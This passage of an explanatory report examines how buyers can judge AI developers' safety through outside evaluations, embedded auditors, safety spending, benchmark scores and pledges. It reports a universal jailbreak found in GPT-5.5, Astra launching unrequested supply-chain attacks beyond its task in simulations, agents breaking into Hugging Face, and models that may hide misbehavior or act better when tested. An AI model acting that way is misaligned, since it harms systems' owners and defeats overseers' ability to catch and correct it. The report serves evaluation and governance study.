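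Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also evaluates models, told NPR that evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

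### What the UK's tests certified

A competent evaluator can find a serious flaw in a model and still be unable to say whether the released product has it, as happened when the UK institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute could not confirm it because it could not properly test the final configuration, but OpenAI was entitled to release the model anyway and did so.

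The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes a September simulation in which the institute tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the limits of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

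The two percentages match 14 and 3 runs out of 48, although the real number of runs may be larger. With 48 runs for each model, chance would rarely produce such a wide gap. But Astra's true rate could then be from about 18 to 43 percent, so the evidence would not support a claim as precise as "five times worse."

The institute established that this version of Astra, in this simulation and without those filters, often attacked systems it had no permission to touch. That is useful to know, and OpenAI could hardly have convinced outsiders of it with a claim of its own, and would hardly have wanted to. The finding doesn't certify that the model is safe. It doesn't quite certify that the model is dangerous either, because customers use Astra with the filters on, and the test doesn't show how many of these attacks the filters would have stopped. The finding may matter more inside OpenAI, if its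 staff run the model without the filters.

It is also unclear whether the result changed the release. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, but the institute's findings did not become public until 28 September, so anyone who bought access in the first three weeks did so without them. OpenAI may well have seen the findings before the launch, but it had already classified the model's hacking abilities as Critical based on its own tests.

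### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a nearly finished model also comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst harm could occur while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July did so during development, when no outside evaluator was examining them.

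METR had run into the same limit with Sol. It took some comfort in the model's open misbehavior, because OpenAI had caught the misbehavior and told METR about it. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR might worry more, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought no ordinary pre-release test could distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehavior.

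On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the developer. They also asked each company to admit several evaluator organizations and let them say where they disagreed.

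Anthropic's first choice appears to break one of these conditions. In mid-September it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators with employee-like access. Accenture already had a separate partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's products, and as NPR noted, neither company's press release mentioned a possible conflict of interest. Accenture has more to lose from an unfavorable report than an evaluator without such a partnership. That doesn't mean its report will be favorable, but a purchasing officer has no way of knowing how much the partnership affects the report.

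OpenAI moved more slowly and chose evaluators with stronger reputations in safety. It named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, and linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord. The table is based on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

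| Evaluator | What it will study | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
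| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The evaluators can see much that outsiders normally can't, including source code, training data and the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, thought OpenAI deserved credit for voluntarily inviting credible organizations. He also thought the arrangement clearly fell short of what Altman had promised, and that Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

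Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions.

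These rights help with a problem from the theory of disclosure. If an evaluator needs permission to publish and can't mention a refusal, outsiders can't tell a suppressed finding from a test that never took place. The developer can then pass for one with nothing to report, as in Dye's model. It can't do so if the evaluator is free to announce the refusal. Customers may still not know what OpenAI withheld, but they can assume the worst, as buyers do in Grossman's model.

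Apollo used its right to speak before it had published any findings. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side had publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

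Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be honest, but it would not certify that the model is safe. Transluce has also said that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a distinction that is easy to miss in debates over what evaluators may see. An evaluator could have full access to a developer's offices and systems and still produce nothing that should change anyone's mind about whether a model is safe. A clean report is evidence of safety only to the extent that the evaluator would have found a problem if there had been one.

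Suppose a purchasing officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer's model has a serious hidden flaw. Suppose also that the evaluator never reports a flaw that isn't there. If the evaluator would find a real flaw 80 percent of the time, then by Bayes's rule a clean report should raise her confidence that the model has no such flaw to 83 percent. If the evaluator sees only one part of training and would find the flaw 20 percent of the time, a clean report should raise her confidence to only 56 percent, though the two reports might be worded identically. So the dispute over Apollo's scope matters even if OpenAI has answered every request within that scope.

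Skill and time limit what evaluators can learn from access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days at first, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The team saw far more than an ordinary evaluator would, but not in a form that people could work through in six days.

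Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific claims and try to verify or falsify them. In OpenAI's pilot, which partly follows this approach, Apollo is examining four claims, including one that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. Specific claims give evaluators something to disprove, unlike a general invitation to examine the developer's work.

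In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors use four AI Assurance Levels to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Level 1 matched the best practice as of January 2026. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At level 2, they see more nonpublic information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all the most capable systems and level 2 soon for the leading developers, but they don't think anyone can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

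OpenAI's pilot goes beyond the access typical of level 1, but it covers only one training run, not the whole company. And if level 4 isn't yet achievable, no current audit can rule out that a developer is deceiving its auditor. A hospital might accept that uncertainty, as it does with most suppliers, but a government worried about catastrophe might not.

The levels would at least stop a quick test and a thorough audit from carrying the same label. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to a model or its surrounding software can make a finding misleading within days. Under such a rule, the UK institute's conclusions about GPT-5.5's safeguards would have expired as soon as OpenAI changed those safeguards. Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more demand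 for auditing but also have much of the expertise.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, and the plants had always chosen and paid these auditors themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

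For two years, the regulator randomly assigned auditors to these plants. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and engineers visited some plants unannounced to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other plants kept the existing audit system.

Under the old system, auditors mostly reported what the plants wanted. Many reported readings were just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit when the true share was 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants they audited then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

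Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It does suggest that the auditors already knew how to measure pollution and that the problem was their incentives.

Lizzeri found that competition can bring out the truth when certifiers never lie, because they then compete by offering more informative certificates. Gujarat's many auditors also competed for business, but they could lie, and plant owners didn't want honest reports. Competition between AI evaluators should help if customers and governments can recognize a rigorous evaluator and prefer its findings. If they can't, it should do harm, because developers will favor whichever evaluator is easiest to please.

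Central payment would be the simplest of these reforms to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that an independent body or a regulator controls and uses to hire the evaluators. Illinois will forbid payments that depend on the result, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for the same ban, but a developer that dislikes a report could presumably still hire someone else the next year, as the plants in Gujarat could.

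Random assignment is harder. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world. Few of them can test for biological weapons risks or study training runs. A lottery could still choose among the three or four qualified for a given job. Re-checks would require giving a second team access to the same model and records, which developers would probably resist on security grounds. They might be more willing to let the second team repeat a small random sample of the first team's tests.

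The Gujarat system relies on the fact that an engineer with the right instrument can measure how much soot leaves a chimney, and on a legal limit to compare it with. Even a perfect copy of the system would lack that basis for some questions about AI. Evaluators can measure the share of attacks that get past a filter in a somewhat similar way, but not whether a model would undermine its developer if it had the chance. If neither the first evaluator nor the second can measure that, a re-check shows only that they agree.

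### Does accepting a test set a developer apart?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let governments test their models, so outsiders can't distinguish between them by whether they allow testing. A developer's refusal may be informative. To learn more, outsiders have to look at the terms of the testing.

Suppose accepting outside tests brings a developer $20 million of business from cautious customers, and a published report of a serious flaw costs it $100 million. A competent evaluator would find such a flaw in 5 percent of safe developers' models and 50 percent of unsafe developers' models. For a weak evaluator, those figures would be 1 percent and 10 percent. The table shows the average gain or loss from accepting tests, in millions of dollars.

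| Terms of the test | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Competent evaluator, free to publish | +15 | −30 |
| Competent evaluator, developer can secretly block publication | +20 | +20 |
| Weak evaluator, free to publish | +19 | +10 |

Only the first arrangement distinguishes the safe developer from the unsafe one. The unsafe developer turns it down because it expects to lose more from exposure than it gains in sales. Both developers accept the other two arrangements, so customers who hear only that "independent experts tested our model" learn nothing about whether the developer is safe. Even the safe developer slightly prefers an arrangement from which customers learn nothing, unless they are willing to pay more for an informative one.

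Outside evaluations are hard to compare when each developer chooses its tester and writes the contract. The four evaluators at OpenAI work under four sets of terms, and in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of their teams. A hospital comparing their work with Accenture's at Anthropic would find differences in the questions tested, the access given and the freedom to publish. In September OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix a problem before publication. A short delay is sensible when a report would help attackers, but it could also let a developer release a model before damaging findings become public.

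A developer that wanted to stand out could publish the whole contract before the work begins. Customers could then see how long the evaluators have, which requests the company may refuse and whether anyone can block the report. Apollo's right to describe the limits of its testing already gives customers some of this information. An unsafe developer would be reluctant to grant that right, so OpenAI's agreement to it is better evidence of safety than the number of evaluators it invited.

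## Does spending on safety research reveal a safer developer?

A competent evaluator deters an unsafe developer from posing as safe because the evaluator could expose it. Safety research might do the same if it would cost an unsafe developer more than a good reputation is worth. A hospital could then learn something about a developer's safety from the size of its research budget, without reading the research.

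*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when an expense can be informative. In its example, employers can't tell two groups of job applicants apart. An employer gains 1 from hiring someone in the first group and 2 from hiring someone in the second. Education teaches neither group anything useful, but y units of it cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and employers then pay each applicant exactly what they gain from hiring that person.

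Spence's critical assumption was that the signal costs less productive applicants more. Economists now call a version of this the *single-crossing condition*, which requires each extra unit of the signal to cost the worse type more. The name comes from a graph in which each type has a curve through the combinations of spending and reputation that it likes equally well. The worse type's curve is steeper, so the two curves cross only once.

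Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $10 million to any developer, and customers trust any developer that has done at least y units of safety research. Each unit costs a safe developer $1 million and an unsafe one $2 million. An unsafe developer gains nothing by meeting the requirement if y is at least 5, because the research would cost it at least $10 million. A safe developer is willing to meet it if y is at most 10. Any requirement between 5 and 10 units therefore separates safe developers from unsafe ones.

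The theory doesn't determine which requirement customers will settle on. A safe developer keeps $4 million if they require six units of research and $1 million if they require nine, but customers learn the same thing either way. In Spence's job market model, the extra three units would be pure waste. But other people can use the results of safety research, so a higher requirement may be good for the public even if developers dislike it.

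Safe developers may be better off if nobody signals. If half of developers are safe and none does research, customers' average opinion is worth $5 million to each developer, which is more than a safe developer keeps after paying for six units of research. Spence showed that the better type can gain from signaling only if the worse type is common enough. With these costs, more than half of developers would have to be unsafe.

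He also found pooling equilibria, in which everyone pays for the signal. Suppose customers distrust any developer that has done fewer than two units of research, but doing two or more doesn't change their opinion of it. Doing two units then earns either type of developer $5 million and costs an unsafe one $4 million, so both types do two units. Having a safety team may now be a similar requirement for large AI companies.

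### Three ways the signal fails

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Assumption | Most a safe developer would do | Most an unsafe developer would do | Requirements that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 units | 5 units | 5 to 10 units |
| Research costs both types $1 million a unit | 10 units | 10 units | None |
| A good reputation is worth $30 million to the unsafe developer | 10 units | 15 units | None |
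| Each unit also earns $3 million through better products | No limit | No limit | None |

If safety research costs both developers the same, the unsafe developer can match anything the safe one is willing to do. Higher costs for the unsafe developer may not prevent this if it values a good reputation more. Suppose a unit of research costs the safe developer $1 million and the unsafe one $2 million, while a good reputation is worth $10 million to the safe developer and $30 million to the unsafe one. The safe developer would do at most 10 units for that reputation, but the unsafe one would do up to 15. A developer that did 12 units would therefore reveal that it was unsafe, because a safe developer would not pay $12 million for a reputation worth $10 million.

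Every developer will do research that pays for itself, so doing it doesn't signal safety. Spence noted that education, too, may stop being a signal if it is too productive relative to its cost. A smaller return doesn't have this effect. If each unit of research earned back half a million dollars, the two types' net costs per unit would be $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and any requirement between about 7 and 20 units would separate them. In practice, returns shrink as a developer does more research, because it will do the most profitable studies first. Only what it spends after the profitable studies run out is informative.

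### Does safety research cost a safe developer less?

Spending on safety research may reveal a safer developer. A safe developer already employs people who know how to test a model for dangerous behavior, while a careless one would have to find them. The safe developer's studies will also tend to produce fewer embarrassing results. And many safety researchers care what their work is for, so a company they distrust may have to pay them more.

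Departures from OpenAI offer some support for the last reason. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company had lost at least six safety researchers within months, in addition to the two leaders of its team for controlling future AI. One of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he quit because he no longer trusted the leadership to handle advanced AI responsibly. People leave jobs for many reasons, but if safety researchers tend to leave developers they consider careless, those developers will find a good safety team expensive to keep.

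However, high spending on safety research may not reveal a safer developer. A rich company can easily afford a budget that would strain a small one, so a large total may show only that the developer is large. Research attracts publicity and recruits whether or not the developer is safe. A developer with more dangerous models may also benefit more from each study, because it has more problems to fix. It may value a good reputation more too, because it has more to fear from regulators.

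An unsafe developer may also want to influence its rivals. Political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modeled a race to build AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that if a company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A developer that secretly intended to race ahead would want its rivals to slow down, and might pay a lot to look cautious.

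In the same model, each company devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more companies enter the race. A shrinking share can therefore reflect a crowded market, so a purchasing officer should compare developers with each other in the same year rather than with their own past.

Developers can also relabel their spending. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, suggested asking how hard a signal is to send without doing what it is supposed to show. A developer can easily publish ethical principles without changing anything. Research takes real work, but a developer can describe ordinary product development as safety research. If a developer reports a $100 million safety budget but would have spent $70 million of it anyway to make its chatbot more useful, only the other $30 million can work as a signal.

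Even an honest developer would find it hard to separate safety research from product development. Alignment research includes training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it less likely to say something harmful and also makes it a better product. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, credit applied alignment research with helping to bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to prominence. Such research pays for itself, so a careless developer would do it too. Research with no obvious use in a product, such as testing whether a model would sabotage its developer, is a better candidate for a signal. But nobody has shown that it costs a safe developer less than a careless one, and the best argument that it does is the one about staff.

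### Counting grades and papers

To compare developers' spending, the purchasing officer would want to know how many safety staff each one has, how much computing power those staff use and how much the company gives to outside researchers. The figures would need common definitions and an independent check. Auditors seldom examine safety spending, so a developer's claim to have spent a lot may be cheap talk.

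Safety grades are a poor substitute for spending figures. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer. In the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Because the grades combine many kinds of conduct, we can't tell from these changes whether either company spent more or less on safety.

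Outsiders can at least count published papers. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an AI model to help classify the papers by title and abstract, and counted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. After they adjusted for joint authorship, these made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'.

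Which company looks best depends on the measure. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities, but Anthropic and OpenAI received the most citations for theirs. The researchers also gathered papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, which biases the comparison against Meta.

A developer can also spend more on research while publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest the company may be keeping work from competitors and has shifted from pure research toward its Gemini products. Counting papers would make such a developer look less committed to safety even if its safety budget had grown.

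Publishing safety research has also become more common. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the number of safety papers at the research venues it studied rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). These counts include university research, but a developer still stands out less for publishing a safety paper as such papers become more common.

Spence pointed out that a signal may be informative for some jobs but not others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not another. Safety research has the same limitation. In a keyword search of all the generative AI papers, Strauss and colleagues found only about nine company papers that dealt with medical settings. So even if a long list of publications showed that a developer was careful about weapons or hacking, the hospital might learn little from it about errors in patient records.

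### Scores that improve without safety work

The purchasing officer could compare models' scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress, instead of counting papers, but some of these scores can rise simply because a model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements, and measures how easily this could happen.

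They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering areas such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined the results into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71 percent. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

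| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It is less biased | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to bypass its rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favors | −0.67 |
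| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A developer could improve its results on those by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. The researchers named public relations as one motive for reporting such results, especially when a company is under public or regulatory pressure.

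If a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, the hospital has a good reason to buy it and may not care about the cause. But a careless developer with enough computing power would get the same score, so the score is weak evidence of how careful the developer is. The developer's care matters for risks the benchmark doesn't cover. Resistance to jailbreaks is better evidence of it, because more capable models in this sample were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting them.

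The 2024 models are now old, but later studies support a qualified version of the finding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, tracked reasoning more closely than it did other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

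Other tests correlate only weakly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores models' tendency toward dangerous behavior in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) evaluated up to 22 models on four tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. On a test of whether agents refuse harmful tasks, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.78 and Mistral-Large 0.24, although the two had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge. Something other than capability must explain that gap. It could be safety work, but the scores don't measure what either company spent on it.

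One of the four tests was also easy to game. Models had to judge whether records of agents' actions were unsafe, and a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The best-known claim about safety spending was a promise of computing power, which is often scarcer than money at an AI company. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

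Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They spoke anonymously, but Jan Leike, who had just resigned as the team's coleader, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

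The promise was also hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking its word. Even keeping the promise in full might have become a small sacrifice, because if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

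In Spence's model, applicants pay for their education before employers reward them for it. OpenAI made its announcement before providing the computing power, so it could gain publicity and recruits in 2023 and decide later how much to provide. A developer that never intended to provide any could have made the same announcement. The team's publications would not have revealed the shortfall either, since the team still released a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

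OpenAI may have spent more on safety elsewhere. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company needed to keep elevating its safety work, and emphasized testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed its safety methods or cut its safety spending, because they had no figure for the total before or after.

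An auditor with access to OpenAI's computing records could have checked the promise every quarter if the company had first defined the total, the schedule and what counted as the team's work. An audit of spending would still not show whether the research was good, but other researchers can judge that by reading it. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) includes such informed judges in a version of Spence's job market, where employers have direct but imperfect information about applicants and some know more than others. A hospital without its own experts could ask independent safety researchers which developers' work they use.

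### Does spending predict fewer incidents?

If safety spending distinguishes safer developers from less safe ones, developers that spend more this year should have fewer serious incidents in later years than those that spend less but have similarly capable and widely used models. Employers in Spence's job-market signaling model learn from this kind of feedback. They see how productive people are after hiring them and adjust the wages they offer for each level of education.

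Comparing developers' safety spending with their incident rates could be misleading, because developers with riskier models may need to spend more. Suppose one developer spends $200 million and has ten incidents per million users, but would have had thirty without the research. Another has a much less risky model, spends $50 million and has five incidents per million users. The developer that spends more has the higher incident rate, even though its research prevented two-thirds of its incidents. Researchers would have to compare models with similar abilities and uses, or look at what happens after a developer changes its budget.

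They would also need a count of incidents that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty or diligence. Anthropic found its three break-ins in 2026 only after it reviewed its own tests, and a developer that never looked would have reported none. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says documented incidents are increasing, but standardized data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time doesn't exist. Hospitals could keep a better record for their own use by logging every serious error in a patient summary, whichever model wrote it.

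Even with good data, there are few developers to compare. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. With that many, a correlation between spending and incidents would have to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. Correlations from small samples can also be unreliable. When Wang and colleagues compared two of their safety tests, the correlation was −0.64 for the first seven models and 0.02 once they had 18.

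If spending on safety research did predict fewer incidents, this could be because the research makes models safer or because careful developers choose to do more of it. A purchasing officer could use spending to pick a safer developer in either case. But a government considering whether to require every developer to spend, say, 10 percent of its budget on safety research would need to know which explanation was right. The requirement would make models safer if the research itself prevents incidents, but if spending is only a sign of care, models would be no safer and the public could no longer use spending to tell careful developers from careless ones.

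A chip shortage would be a quicker test of a developer's commitment to safety. When computing power is scarce, a developer can't use the computing time it gives to safety research to train or sell its next model. Protecting the safety team's share is then a larger sacrifice than funding the team out of spare capacity. OpenAI's refusals in 2023 and 2024 are evidence of this kind, but we can't conclude from them that OpenAI was less careful than its competitors without figures for how those companies treated their own safety teams.

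## Do pledges, delays and pauses reveal a safer developer?

A pledge is more informative if the developer would lose something by breaking it. OpenAI promised computing power to its safety team but named no penalty for breaking that promise. A developer can also give something up immediately, by delaying a release or pausing training.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, sorted such measures into four kinds in its policy brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

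| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, as the commitment continues | Ongoing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset them | Investment in more interpretable models |

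CSET calls a signal costly if the sender would lose something by backing down or failing to follow through. This is a looser test than Spence's, because it doesn't require the signal to be a greater burden for an unsafe developer than for a safe one. A careless company can build a testing facility for the same money as a careful one and then seldom use it. Tied-hands signals, which penalize a company for breaking a commitment, are more promising because a careless company is more likely to want to break it.

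### Anthropic's delay of Claude

A CSET brief compared how two companies had tried to show their commitment to safety. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers interested in the model's risks liked the card, but it did less to persuade others, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush of competing products. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable one. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. Orland (2023) reported that the brief also praised Anthropic for choosing not to turn its technology into a product, to avoid feeding AI hype.

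Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman reprimanded her and said the brief put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism described. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which relays a New Yorker account, says he then tried to turn other directors against her. The directors reportedly compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented some of their views. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat. The writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), thought the brief was only a pretext for Altman to gain control of the board. Even so, Altman's complaint suggests he expected regulators to take a director's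 opinion of her own company seriously.

CSET may have been too generous about the delay, because a developer can also have a more selfish reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that each decide whether to launch in the first of two periods or wait until the second. The first to launch wins a larger share of the market but risks finding out that its technology is unsafe. If the two technologies are similar, the other developer learns from the launch without taking that risk.

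Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe. A launch earns $30 million a year if the model is safe and costs the developer $100 million if it isn't. A developer that goes first loses an average of $9 million in the first year and makes an average of $21 million in the second, because by then it has withdrawn any unsafe model. Its average total is $12 million. If it waits for a rival with the same technology to go first, it can enter in the second year only if the rival's model proved safe. If a latecomer earns $20 million, waiting is worth 70 percent of that, or $14 million, so a developer that cares only about profit will wait. It will go first if a latecomer earns only $15 million, because waiting is then worth $10.5 million.

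Anthropic released Claude after a rival had launched something similar, which a developer would do whether it had delayed for safety or out of self-interest. Self-interest is a less plausible explanation if Anthropic had no reason to expect a rival to launch soon, but outsiders couldn't know what it expected.

The delay also didn't bind Anthropic afterward. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts an assurance that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art with its launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company said outperformed competitors' models. A delay is evidence of a developer's priorities at the time, so a customer who wants to know what they will be next year needs a pledge.

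### When a pledge separates

Suppose customers give $10 million of extra business to any developer that pledges not to release a model until its safeguards pass an outside test. A safe developer has a 0.1 probability of later wanting to break the pledge, while an unsafe one has a 0.6 probability because its safeguards are less likely to be ready. A developer that breaks the pledge pays a penalty F, which may be a fine, lost customers or both. The pledge therefore costs a safe developer 0.1F on average and an unsafe one 0.6F.

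| Penalty | Average cost to a safe developer | Average cost to an unsafe developer | Who makes the pledge |
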